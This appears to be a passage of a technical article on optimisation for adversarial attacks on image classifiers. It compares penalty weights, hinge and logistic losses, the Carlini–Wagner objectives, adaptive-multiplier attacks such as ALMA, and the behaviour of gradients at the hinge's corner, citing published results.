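A penalty is exact if the combined problem returns the true constrained solution for every weight c above some finite value. In the linear case, the distance term has a slope of 2 at that solution, so the weighted penalty must have an opposing slope of 2 there. The squared hinge has zero slope at the boundary, so no finite c works. The logistic loss has a slope of ½ there, so only c = 4 works. The hinge has a corner at the boundary, where its weighted slope jumps from 0 to c. Any slope in between can balance the distance term, so every c of at least 2 works.

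By the same reasoning, a loss that is zero for every successful input and differentiable everywhere cannot be an exact penalty, because its slope at the boundary must be zero. The required slope, 2 in this example, is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint, which is the rate at which the minimum of ½s² would rise if the attacker had to push the gap a little further.

The hinge can also be exact on a deep network. Suppose that from any failed input, some adversarial example lies within L times the remaining gap u. Let r be the distance from the original image to its nearest adversarial example. By the triangle inequality, every failed perturbation δ satisfies r ≤ ‖δ‖ + L·u. If c ≥ L, then ‖δ‖ + c·u ≥ r, so no failed input has a lower objective than the nearest adversarial example, whose objective is r. The proof uses ‖δ‖ rather than its square, and it concerns the global minimum, which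 gradient descent may miss.

Inexact penalties can also slow the search. With the squared hinge, the curvature of the combined objective is 1 + 2c towards the boundary and 1 along it. At c = 100, the step size must stay below about 0.01 to avoid diverging towards the boundary, which makes movement along the boundary very slow. The hinge avoids this curvature, although its corner can make the search oscillate.

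### Searching for c

A large c can make a hinge attack worse in practice, even though in theory every c above the threshold has the same optimal solution. Carlini and Wagner ran their hinge attack on MNIST with values of c from 0.01 to 100. The attack rarely succeeded below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but found larger perturbations. They explain that with a large c, the first steps follow whichever direction reduces the loss fastest and ignore the distance, and on a non-convex network gradient descent then settles on a worse solution.

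Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c whose solution fools the model. This rule gave a distance within 5% of the one from the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases. They find c by binary search, raising it after a failure and lowering it after a success. When they compared losses, they used 20 search steps of 10,000 Adam iterations each, or 200,000 iterations per image and target class.

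Searching for c also fixes the problem with the logistic loss. In the linear example, the smallest successful value is c = 4, which is exactly the value at which the logistic loss gives the right answer. This may help explain why Carlini and Wagner, who searched for c separately in each case, found almost equal distances with the hinge and logistic losses on the logits.

The logistic loss does worse than the hinge when c is not searched separately for each image. Suppose three images have starting gaps of 1, 2 and 3 in the same linear setting and share c = 4. The hinge returns the exact distances of 1, 2 and 3. The logistic loss returns 1.51, 2.00 and 2.49, so the first perturbation is about 50% longer than necessary and the third is too short to succeed. Lowering the softplus temperature to 0.1 would reduce these errors. For the middle image, c = 4 would still give the exact distance, and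 at c = 10 the distance would drop from 2.90 to 2.13.

In the linear case, searching over c doesn't help the squared hinge, because no value of c makes the attack succeed. An attacker can fix this by requiring a buffer k beyond the boundary, with the loss max(0, u + k)². The attack then reaches s = 2 at c = 1/k, for example at c = 10 when k = 0.1. A larger c makes the attack overshoot, but by less than k.

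The best c also depends on the scale of the model. For a linear gap that starts at u₀, the hinge becomes exact at c = u₀/‖∇u‖². That value is 2 in the one-dimensional example and 0.05 in the toy cat model, where the gap starts at 1 and the squared gradient norm is 20. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) reports that on real networks the best c varies by orders of magnitude between images and between models. Searching for it on every image is usually too slow for defenders who want to test a model quickly or train on adversarial examples.

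### Adapting the multiplier during the attack

An augmented Lagrangian method replaces the search with a running estimate μ of the Lagrange multiplier. In the textbook version, the attacker adds the following term to the distance, where ρ controls its curvature:

[max(0, μ + ρu)² − μ²] / (2ρ)

The attacker minimises the sum, replaces μ with the slope of this term at the solution, and repeats. In the linear example, the minimum is at s = (μ + 2ρ)/(1 + ρ), and the new μ equals that s. Starting from μ = 1 with ρ = 1, the distances are 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and 1.94, so the error halves in each round. The curvature towards the boundary is 2 in every round. To get as close as the fourth round, a plain squared hinge would need c = 15.5, which gives a curvature of 32.

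Rony and colleagues found the standard algorithm too slow for attacks, which usually run for a few hundred iterations. Their ALMA attack updates the perturbation and the multiplier together at every iteration. Its constraint is a form of the DLR loss that is negative exactly when the prediction is wrong and never exceeds 1. They also chose a penalty with a steeper slope. At their initial values, μ = ρ = 1, the slope is 3.5 when the constraint value is 1 and 0.25 when it is −1. The multiplier therefore rises quickly while the attack is failing and falls after it succeeds.

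Updating μ at every iteration made it spike, and each spike pushed the image further from the original than necessary. Rony and colleagues smoothed μ with a moving average that keeps 90% of the old value. On one MNIST image, this cut the final ℓ2 distance from 2.13 to 1.71. If the attack has not found an adversarial example and the constraint has barely improved over ten iterations, it multiplies ρ by 1.2. The step size stays constant until the first success and then decays to a hundredth of its initial value, so the attack first looks for any adversarial example, then for a closer one.

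### Replacing c with a radius

Another family of attacks has no penalty term. At each iteration, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), an ℓ2 attack from 2019, takes a normalised gradient step on the loss and projects the result onto a sphere around the original image. It shrinks the sphere if the current image already fools the model and enlarges it if not. The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) extends this method to other distance measures.

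Since the objective contains only the loss and the step is normalised, the attack again follows the same path with each loss until it first succeeds. When the image already fools the model, the hinge has no gradient, so a hinge version would only shrink the perturbation without changing its direction. The logistic loss and the plain gap still have a gradient there and would keep turning the perturbation towards a closer part of the boundary. These attacks spend many iterations on images that already fool the model, so a loss clipped at zero would waste many of them.

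Rony and colleagues compared the three approaches with Carlini and Wagner's attack on three CIFAR-10 models (small colour photographs in ten classes) and three ImageNet models. The table gives the geometric mean of the models' median ℓ2 distances. Every attack in the table succeeded on more than 99% of the images.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 distance | ImageNet distance | Forward passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
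| Carlini–Wagner, with a search for c | 0.40 | 0.57 | 67,479–78,081 |
| DDN | 0.42 | 0.50 | 1,000 |
| FMN | 0.40 | 0.36 | 1,000 |
| ALMA | 0.38 | 0.35 | 1,000 |

On MNIST, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on only 3% of images for one robustly trained model, though it averaged nearly 86,000 forward passes across the models. ALMA with 1,000 iterations was the only ℓ2 attack in the comparison to succeed on every image for all four models.

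### How the adaptive attacks rank

Developers tend to choose comparisons that suit their own attack, so independent tests are useful. Cinà and colleagues gave every attack the same limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. An attack gets their top optimality score of 100 if it matches, on every image, the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found. The Carlini–Wagner attack normally uses 10,000 steps in each of several runs, so they shortened its search for c to fit the limit. The table gives ℓ2 scores on their five CIFAR-10 models for the best-scoring implementation of DDN and the AdvLib library's versions of the other attacks.

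| Model | DDN | FMN | ALMA | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.0 | 97.5 | 98.9 | 96.0 |
| Certified defence | 88.7 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 58.2 |
| Training against unseen attacks | 97.9 | 93.7 | 62.5 | 81.3 |
| Defence that obscures gradients | 83.2 | 81.2 | 37.6 | 79.0 |
| Adversarial training with data augmentation | 96.6 | 96.4 | 98.4 | 94.4 |
| Mean | 92.9 | 90.8 | 76.0 | 81.8 |

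DDN ranked first for ℓ2 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. ALMA was the best attack on the adversarially trained model in the last row but did badly on two other models, so its mean score was lower than the shortened Carlini–Wagner attack's. Implementation mattered as much as the method. On the model trained against unseen attacks, the Carlini–Wagner attack scored from 44.8 to 95.2, depending on which library implemented it.

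A newer benchmark by Scionis and colleagues reverses the order of DDN and ALMA. It searches for the combination of attacks that finds the smallest perturbations within a total query budget. A greedy procedure repeatedly gives queries to the attack that most improves the combined result per added query. The pool excludes the Carlini–Wagner attack. For ℓ2, the procedure gave an ALMA run the maximum of 1,000 queries at every budget and never selected DDN or FMN. At the largest budget, 12,000 queries, it gave 3,000 to ALMA and 6,100 to PDGD, a primal-dual attack that also updates a multiplier. It gave the other 2,900 to a smallest-perturbation version of PGD that uses cross-entropy and the DLR loss.

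Which of the two rankings matters depends on whether one can run several attacks. DDN is a better choice for someone who can run only one attack on an unfamiliar defence. An attack with uneven results, such as ALMA, is more useful in a combination, because other attacks can succeed on the models where it fails. On 29 of 30 models, the ℓ2 combination with 12,000 queries gave a robust accuracy no higher than that of AutoAttack, the standard evaluation suite. Methods that adapt the multiplier therefore do well in the newest ℓ2 results, but no single way of handling the constraint is best on every model.

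### Counterfactual explanations

Finding a counterfactual explanation is the same optimisation problem. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed explaining a model's decision by the smallest change to a person's data that would have produced a different output. They minimise λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where f(x′) is the model's output for the altered data x′, y′ is the desired output and d is a weighted sum of the changes. They raise λ until the output is within a chosen tolerance of y′.

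In the linear example, if the desired output is exactly at the threshold, the squared loss is λ(2 − s)² and the solution is s = 4λ/(1 + 2λ), as with the squared hinge. No finite λ reaches the threshold, so the procedure has to accept any output within a tolerance of it. This suits the cases that Wachter and colleagues worked through, where the goal was a particular score, such as a predicted diabetes risk of 0.5.

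With a yes-or-no decision and a desired probability of 1, the squared loss has the opposite problem and can move the data too far. Let the probability of approval be 1/(1 + e^(2−s)), so approval again begins at s = 2. If distance is measured as ½s², the squared loss moves the data by the required 2 at λ = 8, but by 3.75 at λ = 100. Ramaravind Mothilal, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan chose the hinge on the logit for this reason in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*. They generate several counterfactuals at once and add a reward for differences between them. Once a counterfactual has cleared the hinge, the hinge loss has no gradient, and only the distance and the diversity reward affect it.

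The buffer of 1 in their hinge makes it an exact penalty for a stricter condition than approval. In the linear example, this hinge returns s = 3 for every weight of 3 or more, which is 50% farther than necessary. A squared loss with λ tuned to 8 would give a closer counterfactual, but the right λ differs from person to person. A hinge without the buffer would return s = 2 for every weight of 2 or more, leaving the person exactly on the threshold.

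## What did Carlini and Wagner find when they compared seven attack losses?

Carlini and Wagner chose the hinge on the logits after testing it against six alternatives. They compared a hinge with a logistic loss in otherwise identical attacks, once on the logits and once on the softmax probabilities, and the two losses performed almost alike both times. Switching from probabilities to logits, however, raised the success rate on the hardest targets from under 20% to 100%.

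### The seven objectives

Carlini and Wagner required each objective f to be at most zero exactly when the model predicts the target class t. Let p_t be the probability of the target, and let v be the probability gap, which is the largest other probability minus p_t. As before, u is the gap in logits, and softplus(x) = log(1 + e^x). In that notation, the formulas they printed are:

| Objective | Formula as printed | Description |
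|---|---|---|
| f1 | 1 − (cross-entropy of t) | cross-entropy |
| f2 | max(0, v) | hinge on probabilities |
| f3 | softplus(v) − log 2 | logistic loss on probabilities |
| f4 | max(0, 0.5 − p_t) | hinge on the target's probability |
| f5 | −log(2p_t − 2) | logarithm of the target's probability |
| f6 | max(0, u) | hinge on logits |
| f7 | softplus(u) − log 2 | logistic loss on logits |

Subtracting log 2 makes f3 and f7 zero at a tie and doesn't move their minimum. f4 is stricter than the attack requires, because in a ten-class model the target class can win with a probability of 0.3, where f4 is still positive. The formulas for f1 and f5 contain errors, which affect how to read two rows of the results.

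### The set-up

The attacker has to keep every pixel between 0 and 1, and Carlini and Wagner tried three ways to do this. Projected descent clips the image after every step. This can work badly with momentum-based optimisers, since clipping changes the starting point of the next step. Clipped descent lets pixels leave the range and clips them only inside the loss. The loss then has a zero derivative with respect to a pixel that has drifted far outside, so the search can get stuck. The third method, a change of variables, expresses each altered pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimises w, which can take any value. The tanh function lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel is always valid.

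Carlini and Wagner tested each objective with each method for keeping pixel values in range on 1,000 random instances, searching for the penalty weight c separately each time. Plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum and Adam all gave solutions of the same quality, but Adam converged much faster. It usually came within 5% of the optimum in 1,000 iterations, well under the 10,000 they allowed at each search step.

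All the attacks were targeted. An untargeted attack on a classifier with 80% accuracy would succeed on a fifth of the inputs without changing them. For each image, the "average case" uses a randomly chosen wrong class, the "best case" uses the wrong class that turns out easiest to reach, and the "worst case" uses the one that turns out hardest.

The MNIST network was 99.5% accurate. The CIFAR-10 network was 80% accurate, compared with 98% on its training images, so it had overfitted heavily. Carlini and Wagner found the same ordering of the objectives on both data sets and reported only the MNIST results. The table gives the mean ℓ2 distance for attacks that used the change of variables, with the success rate in brackets.

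| Objective | Easiest target | Average target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1, cross-entropy | 2.46 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| f2, hinge on probabilities | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| f3, logistic on probabilities | 4.54 (77%) | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| f4, hinge on target's probability | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| f5, log of target's probability | 1.97 (100%) | 3.58 (100%) | 6.42 (100%) |
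| f6, hinge on logits | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
| f7, logistic on logits | 1.96 (100%) | 3.53 (100%) | 6.20 (100%) |

The means cover only successful attacks, which favors objectives that often fail. On the hardest targets, f2 has a mean distance of 2.93, less than half that of f6, but it succeeded on only 18% of the instances, presumably those that needed the smallest changes. The comparison is fairer on the easiest targets, where f2 succeeded on 80% of the instances and f6 on all of them, and f2's mean distance was more than twice that of f6.

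### Hinge against logistic

On logits, the logistic loss gave distances 1% longer than the hinge on the easiest targets, 2% longer on average and 3% longer on the hardest. Across all three pixel methods, the hinge gave shorter distances in eight of nine such comparisons, never by more than 3%. The logistic loss gave a shorter distance in the other, 1.94 against 1.95. The choice of pixel method made a larger difference. With the hinge, clipped descent gave a distance of 7.50 on the hardest targets, 24% longer than the change of variables did.

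The hinge and logistic losses had similarly poor results on probabilities with the change of variables. Projected descent raised the success rates on the hardest targets to 53% for the hinge and 59% for the logistic loss, at mean distances of 18.90 and 24.01. The largest possible distance between two MNIST images is 28, the square root of their 784 pixels, so many of these adversarial examples must have looked nothing like the originals.

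An earlier version of the paper also includes results for objectives written in untargeted form. On logits, the hinge and logistic losses were again nearly tied under the change of variables, with mean distances of 1.11 and 1.13. Carlini and Wagner gave a standard deviation of 0.38 for both. With 1,000 instances, the standard error of each mean is about 0.012, so the difference of 0.02 could easily be noise if the two runs used independent instances. With projected descent, the logistic loss did better, with a mean distance of 1.14 against 1.27 for the hinge.

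The comparison on probabilities was less stable. In the earlier version of the paper, the hinge loss succeeded on 78% of instances and the logistic loss on 53%, but this difference nearly vanished in the final table. Carlini and Wagner don't explain the change. The two losses nearly tie on logits in both versions, which makes that result more dependable.

### Why logits beat probabilities

Carlini and Wagner's explanation starts from how the model's outputs change along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example. For the first 1,000 test images of each data set, they found that the target's logit rises almost linearly along that line, with a correlation above 0.9. The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped logistic curve that is nearly flat at the original image and climbs steeply close to the decision boundary.

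Suppose there are two classes, and the gap starts at 14 logits and falls by one logit for each unit of distance. The target's probability at the start is then 1/(1 + e^14), or about 2^(−20). The attacker minimises ‖δ‖ + c·f, and a short step away from the original image increases ‖δ‖ by the length of the step. The step therefore lowers the total only if c times the rate at which f falls is greater than 1. The same condition applies near the boundary, where f falls at a different rate.

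| Objective | c needed to leave the original | c needed near the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| f2, hinge on probabilities | 600,000 | 2 |
| f3, logistic on probabilities | 820,000 | 4 |
| f4, hinge on target's probability | 1,200,000 | 4 |
| f6, hinge on logits | 1 | 1 |
| f7, logistic on logits | 1 | 2 |

With a loss on probabilities, any c large enough to start the attack is at least 200,000 times too large when the image nears the boundary, so the loss overwhelms the distance term. The binary search over c doesn't help, because c is constant within each run and no single value works at both the start and the end. With a loss on logits, one c works for the whole run. Swapping the hinge for the logistic loss changes the required c by a factor of at most 2 in either pair, which is consistent with the small differences in the results.

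Carlini and Wagner made this argument for f1 and f4, and the same arithmetic applies to f2 and f3. They also tested it by letting c range from 10^(−10) to 10^10, and the average c for f4 was 10^6, close to what the two-class example requires. The correlation is weaker evidence because it describes the straight line to the finished adversarial example, and gradient descent may not follow that line.

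A loss can avoid the problem of a tiny initial slope without using logits directly, because the logarithm of a probability undoes the exponential in the softmax. With two classes, −log p_t is the logistic loss on the logit gap. This probably explains why f5 did nearly as well as f6 and f7.

### Two formulas that cannot be right as printed

Cross-entropy is −log p_t, so the printed f1 is 1 + log p_t. Minimising it lowers the target's probability instead of raising it. For the toy cat picture with "bird" as the target, p_t is 0.035, so f1 is about −2.35 and the printed rule would count the unaltered picture as a success. The printed f5 takes the logarithm of 2p_t − 2, which is never positive because p_t is at most 1, so f5 is undefined.

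The earlier version of the paper suggests how the errors arose. Its objectives use the probability p_y of the true class, which an untargeted attacker wants to lower:

- f1 = 1 + log p_y
- f4 = max(0, p_y − 0.5)
- f5 = −log(2 − 2p_y)

All three fall as p_y falls, as an untargeted attack requires. A targeted attacker wants to lower 1 − p_t instead. Replacing p_y with 1 − p_t turns f4 into max(0, 0.5 − p_t), which is the formula in the final paper. The same substitution gives 1 + log(1 − p_t) for f1 and −log(2p_t) for f5. Most likely, Carlini and Wagner converted f4 correctly for the final version but made mistakes in f1 and f5.

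The reconstructed f1 also fits the gradients that Carlini and Wagner measured. In the two-class example its slope is p_t, which is about 2^(−20) at the start and 2^(−1) at the boundary. They report the same two values for the average gradient of f1 at the original image and at the closest adversarial example. This doesn't prove the reconstruction is right, because their gradients are with respect to the pixels and the passage switches between the labels f1 and f4. Their explanation also doesn't account for the success rates. f4 starts with the same tiny slope as the reconstructed f1, yet f4 failed on 76% of the hardest targets and f1 never failed. The ℓ2 attack code they released uses the hinge on logits, so it can't be used to check which formulas produced the other rows.

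### Was cross-entropy really the worst loss?

Carlini and Wagner called cross-entropy (f1) the worst-performing objective and pointed out that earlier work had recommended it most often. The final table doesn't support that ranking as stated, because the f1 attack always succeeded, with distances 25% to 29% longer than those of f6, while f2, f3 and f4 often failed. The ranking fits the paper's earlier version better, where f1 had the longest mean distance with every method of keeping pixels in the valid range. Under the change of variables, its mean distance was 2.03, against 1.11 for f6.

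The earlier version also gives a different reason for the result. The logarithm of the true class's probability has no lower limit, so an attack can keep reducing the loss long after the model has changed its prediction, and it ends up with a confident but distant adversarial example. Both reasons can hold for this kind of objective, because its slope is tiny at the start and largest after the attack succeeds.

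Neither reason applies to the cross-entropy of the target class, −log p_t, because its slope is close to 1 at the start and shrinks after success. Szegedy and colleagues minimised this loss in 2013, and the reconstructed f5 is the same loss apart from the constant. If the reconstruction is right, the f5 row is the fair test of the older recommendation. The f5 loss had no failures, and its distances were 2%, 3% and 6% longer than f6's on the easiest, average and hardest targets.

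Lowering the true class's probability can also fail because of rounding. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on two small CIFAR-10 networks with the untargeted f1, which is 1 minus the cross-entropy of the true class. The attack succeeded on 88.62% of images for a network trained without regularisation and on 93.41% for one trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. With the hinge on logits, it succeeded on 100% for both. On every image where the attack with f1 failed, the cross-entropy had been rounded to zero, so its gradient gave no useful direction.

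### How far the result carries

The experiment covers small, undefended networks and targeted attacks that minimise distance. The long search for c also helps the logistic loss, which needs a tuned c, so the difference between f6 and f7 might be larger for an attacker who uses 100 iterations and a fixed c.

The ranking of probabilities and logits can reverse in fixed-budget attacks, which have no c. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ran PGD with sign steps against 29 of the most robust image classifiers on a public leaderboard. They compared cross-entropy, the DLR loss, the logit gap and the probability gap, which is the quantity inside f2. The probability gap gave the lowest robust accuracy on every model. For one large ImageNet model, robust accuracy was 57.97% with the probability gap, 59.31%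 with the logit gap, 59.47% with cross-entropy and 59.80% with DLR.

Sign steps explain most of the reversal. They discard the size of the gradient, so the tiny initial slope that made f2 perform badly in 2016 no longer matters unless it rounds to zero. Only the gradient's direction then affects the attack. With two classes, the probability gap rises whenever the logit gap does, so attacks using either gap would follow the same path. With more classes, the probability gap also depends on the other logits. Xie and colleagues show that its gradient is a weighted mixture of the gradients of the untargeted and targeted cross-entropies. The probability gap's advantage was largest on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. There it averaged 1.22 percentage points over the best of the other losses.

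Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *LP-BFGS attack*, compared three losses in an attack that alters only a few pixels and uses estimates of second derivatives. The losses were one based on cross-entropy, the hinge on logits, and "CW LOG", a hinge on the logarithms of the probabilities. The softmax denominator cancels in log p_y − log p_i, leaving z_y − z_i, so CW LOG is the hinge on logits written another way and, despite its name, isn't a logistic loss. In exact arithmetic, the two hinges would produce the same attack.

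Neither of these later comparisons includes the logistic loss on the logit gap, so the direct evidence comparing it with the hinge still comes mainly from the 2016 experiment. Adding it to a test like Xie and colleagues' would tell us little, because an attack that uses sign steps follows the same path with either loss until it succeeds. A more informative test would run both losses in a smallest-perturbation attack on large, robustly trained models, with few iterations and one c shared by all the images.

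## Does it matter that the hinge loss is not differentiable at one point?

The hinge loss max(0, u) has no derivative at u = 0, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. This corner barely affects a fixed-budget attack, which only passes through it. A smallest-perturbation attack ends at the corner, so its iterates can jump back and forth across it unless the attacker takes precautions.

### The case for a smooth loss

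At a corner of a convex function, an optimiser can use a subgradient in place of the derivative. A subgradient is the slope of any line that touches the function at that point and never rises above it. For the hinge, every number from 0 to 1 is a subgradient at u = 0.

Subgradients need not shrink near a minimum. The slope of |x| is 1 or −1 however close x is to zero, so a step of fixed size can jump over the minimum, whereas the slope of x² shrinks with x and the steps shorten. *A Gentle Introduction to Gradient-Based Optimization and Variational Inequalities for Machine Learning* (2023) points out that a subgradient step can therefore increase the function, so the subgradient method is not a descent method. If the slopes are at most G and the start lies within R of the minimum, the best fixed step size for T steps is R/(G√T). The error of the average iterate then shrinks at the 1/√T rate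 mentioned earlier, compared with 1/T for a smooth function. Cutting the guaranteed error tenfold therefore takes a hundred times as many steps, compared with ten times as many for a smooth function.

The hinge does better than this in a smallest-perturbation attack on a linear model, because the objective also contains the squared distance, whose constant curvature α makes the objective strongly convex. *Convex Optimization* (2014) proves that with a step size of 2/(α(t + 1)) at step t, the error of a weighted average of the iterates after T steps is at most 2L²/(α(T + 1)), where L is the largest slope. The hinge therefore reaches the 1/T rate too, although the error shrinks exponentially for a loss that is both smooth and strongly convex.

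Quasi-Newton methods, such as BFGS and its limited-memory version L-BFGS, estimate curvature from the change in the gradient between successive points. Szegedy and colleagues used L-BFGS in their 2013 attack, with cross-entropy as the loss. With the hinge loss, these estimates are misleading when a step crosses the corner. The curvature is zero on either side, but the slope changes by 1 across the corner no matter how short the step is, so a step of 0.01 gives an estimated curvature of 100 and a step of 0.001 gives 1,000.

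In practice, full BFGS is very effective on functions with corners, according to *Behavior of Limited Memory BFGS when Applied to Nonsmooth Functions* (2020), although convergence proofs cover only special cases. Its computation per step grows with the square of the number of variables, which is too much for large images. *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics* (2022) notes that the general-purpose solvers Knitro and Ipopt accept only continuously differentiable functions, which also rules out the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances. It instead uses PyGRANSO, a solver that allows corners. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) applies PyGRANSO to both attack problems, but does not aim to beat the standard attacks on the usual distances.

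A smooth loss does not make the whole attack smooth. Many image classifiers consist largely of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute max(0, t), the same function as the hinge, and so have the same corner at t = 0. In a network with three hidden layers of 256 ReLUs, replacing the hinge with the logistic loss removes one corner and leaves 768. The network is also not convex in its input, so neither rate applies to an attack on it.

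### What software returns at a corner

The inputs where u is exactly zero normally form a thin surface, like a line in a plane, so a randomly placed point has probability zero of landing on it. If an iterate does land there, libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow still return a number. They compute gradients by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each operation in a program, and the result at a corner depends on how the program is written. Bolte and Pauwels (2020), in *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning*, coded max(0, t) in three equivalent ways, and TensorFlow gave derivatives of 0, 1 and ½ at t = 0. Subtracting the first version from the second gives a function that is zero everywhere, but its computed derivative at t = 0 is 1.

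In *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*, Bolte and Pauwels (2019) showed why these errors rarely matter. A conservative field assigns one or more candidate gradients to every point. Adding up the candidates' slopes along any path must give the exact change in the function, whichever candidates one picks. They prove that the candidates equal the true gradient except on a set of zero volume, and that automatic differentiation produces a conservative field. In their 2020 paper, they consider a class of functions that includes both the hinge and the largest entry of a list, and prove that stochastic gradient training from a random start avoids the false stationary points that automatic differentiation creates. That theorem does not cover attacks with sign steps and clipping, which visit a much more regular set of points.

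Rounding makes exact zeros more common than the theory predicts. Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, trained two copies of a network on MNIST with the same starting weights and data, setting the ReLU's derivative at zero to 0 in one and 1 in the other. The weights were identical until iteration 65, when the input to one ReLU was exactly zero, and then diverged. They also ran the whole MNIST data set through a network with 1,000 random sets of weights. The choice of derivative changed the gradient computed for at least one image in 40% of the sets with 32-bit arithmetic, all of them with 16-bit and none with 64-bit.

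Rounding can make an attack land exactly on u = 0. The usual software then gives the hinge a slope of 0, so a fixed-budget attack would stop at a tie. Minimising the gap u itself, without clipping it at zero, avoids this.

### Oscillation at the decision boundary

In the linear example used earlier for penalty methods, the attacker minimises ½s² + c·max(0, 2 − s), and the nearest adversarial example is at a distance of s = 2. With a step size of η, gradient descent does the following:

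- if s < 2, it adds η(c − s) to s
- if s > 2, it subtracts ηs from s

Just short of the boundary, a step carries the attack forward by about η(c − 2). Just past it, only the distance term has a gradient, and it pulls the attack back by about 2η. For c above 2, once the attack has crossed the boundary, every later iterate lies between 2 − 2η and 2 + η(c − 2). This band has width ηc. For c = 10 and η = 0.01, it runs from 1.98 to 2.08. An attack that starts at s = 0 crosses the boundary at step 23 and continues

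2.064, 2.043, 2.023, 2.003, 1.983, 2.063, ...

When c = 10, about one iterate in five fails to fool the model, because four backward steps undo one forward step. For other values of c, the share of failures is about 2/c. The penalty pulls with strength c on only those iterates, so its average pull is 2, which equals the Lagrange multiplier.

A larger c widens the band. At c = 100 it runs from 1.98 to 2.98, so the last iterate can be almost 50% too far away. For any linear gap, the width is ηc‖∇u‖, so steeper logits require shorter steps to keep the same width.

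The logistic loss doesn't oscillate at η = 0.01, but at c = 10 it settles at 2.90, farther out than any point in the hinge's band. A softplus with a temperature of 0.06 settles at 2.08 and works with step sizes up to about 0.04. At that step size, the hinge's band would run from 1.92 to 2.32. Smoothing allows longer steps but leaves a small permanent error.

An attacker who keeps the hinge can shrink the steps, which narrows the band in proportion. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) start tuning an attack with the Adam optimiser and a step size of 0.1, which they divide by ten halfway through the attack and again three quarters of the way through. Shrinking the steps also helps in fixed-budget attacks for other reasons, such as defences that obscure gradients.

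Keeping the best point found takes almost no extra computation. In the sequence above, the closest successful iterate is 2.003, within 0.2% of the optimum, while an attacker who returned the last iterate might return a failure. The attack in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (Yamamura, Sato and colleagues, 2022) keeps the best point for a fixed budget, and also restarts from that point whenever it halves its step size.

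Bisection avoids gradients near the corner. Ding and colleagues run PGD within an initial budget, then bisect along the line from the original image through the PGD result to find the point where a smoothed gap reaches zero. Each step halves the interval, so their ten steps shrink it about a thousandfold.

### Switching between rival classes

The gap is also not differentiable where two rival classes tie for the largest logit. The effect of these ties depends on whether the optimiser is raising or lowering that logit.

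An untargeted attack lowers the gap between the true class's logit and the largest wrong-class logit. On a linear model, this gap has a ridge where two wrong classes tie for the largest logit, and a descent step from either side moves away from the ridge. The iterates therefore don't oscillate, but the starting point decides which wrong class the attack moves toward, and that class may be unable to overtake the true class within the perturbation budget. Gowal and colleagues give a one-dimensional example with three classes where PGD with two random starts succeeds only 75% of the time. They also tested a million random linear classifiers with three classes. On inputs where an adversarial example existed, PGD with two starts found one 96.16% of the time, and 92.39% of the time when only one wrong class was reachable.

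Smoothing the maximum doesn't remove the ridge, and their analysis also covers cross-entropy. Like Robey and colleagues, they assign one fixed rival class to each restart. On a linear model with a convex budget, this always finds an adversarial example if one exists, provided that each rival class is used in at least one restart.

On deep networks, PGD seems to switch rivals too rarely. Yamamura and colleagues counted the switches on CIFAR-10 with the logit gap as the loss. With Croce and Hein's automatic PGD, the rival changed at least once on only 1.36% of images. Yamamura and colleagues' own attack mixes part of the previous search direction into each step, and its rival changed on 42.47% of images, 2.14 times on average. Among the images on which only their attack succeeded, 96.14% ended with a different rival from automatic PGD's. Their attack had the higher success rate on 63 of 64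 robust models, though usually by less than one percentage point. The largest difference was 6.1 points, on a model from Ding and colleagues.

A targeted attack lowers the largest rival logit, so the loss has a valley where the top two rivals tie, and the iterates can oscillate across it. For example, an attacker who wants the toy cat picture classified as "bird" takes sign steps of 0.1. The cat and dog logits go from 3 and 2 to 2.7 and 2.3, then to 2.4 and 2.6. The dog logit is now larger, so the next step reverses the last one, and the gap between the largest rival logit and the bird logit alternates between 2.7 and 2.6. The attack can't succeed in this model, because the cat and dog logits always add up to 5 and the gap can't fall below 2.5. But the same oscillation can slow an attack that could succeed.

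Replacing the maximum with log-sum-exp changes nothing here if the attacker uses sign steps, because the gradient's sign still flips whenever a different logit becomes the largest. It does help with raw gradients, because as the two logits approach a tie, their opposing gradients nearly cancel and the steps shorten.

### The evidence from MMA training

Training also lowers the largest rival logit, but by changing the weights. MMA training approximates the smallest successful perturbation for each correctly classified training image, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image, which pushes the decision boundary away from the original. Ding and colleagues found the gradients of the logit margin unstable, so they use its log-sum-exp version to find the perturbation and cross-entropy, whose gradient has the same direction, to update the weights. They also object that the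 plain margin ignores every logit except those of the true class and the largest rival.

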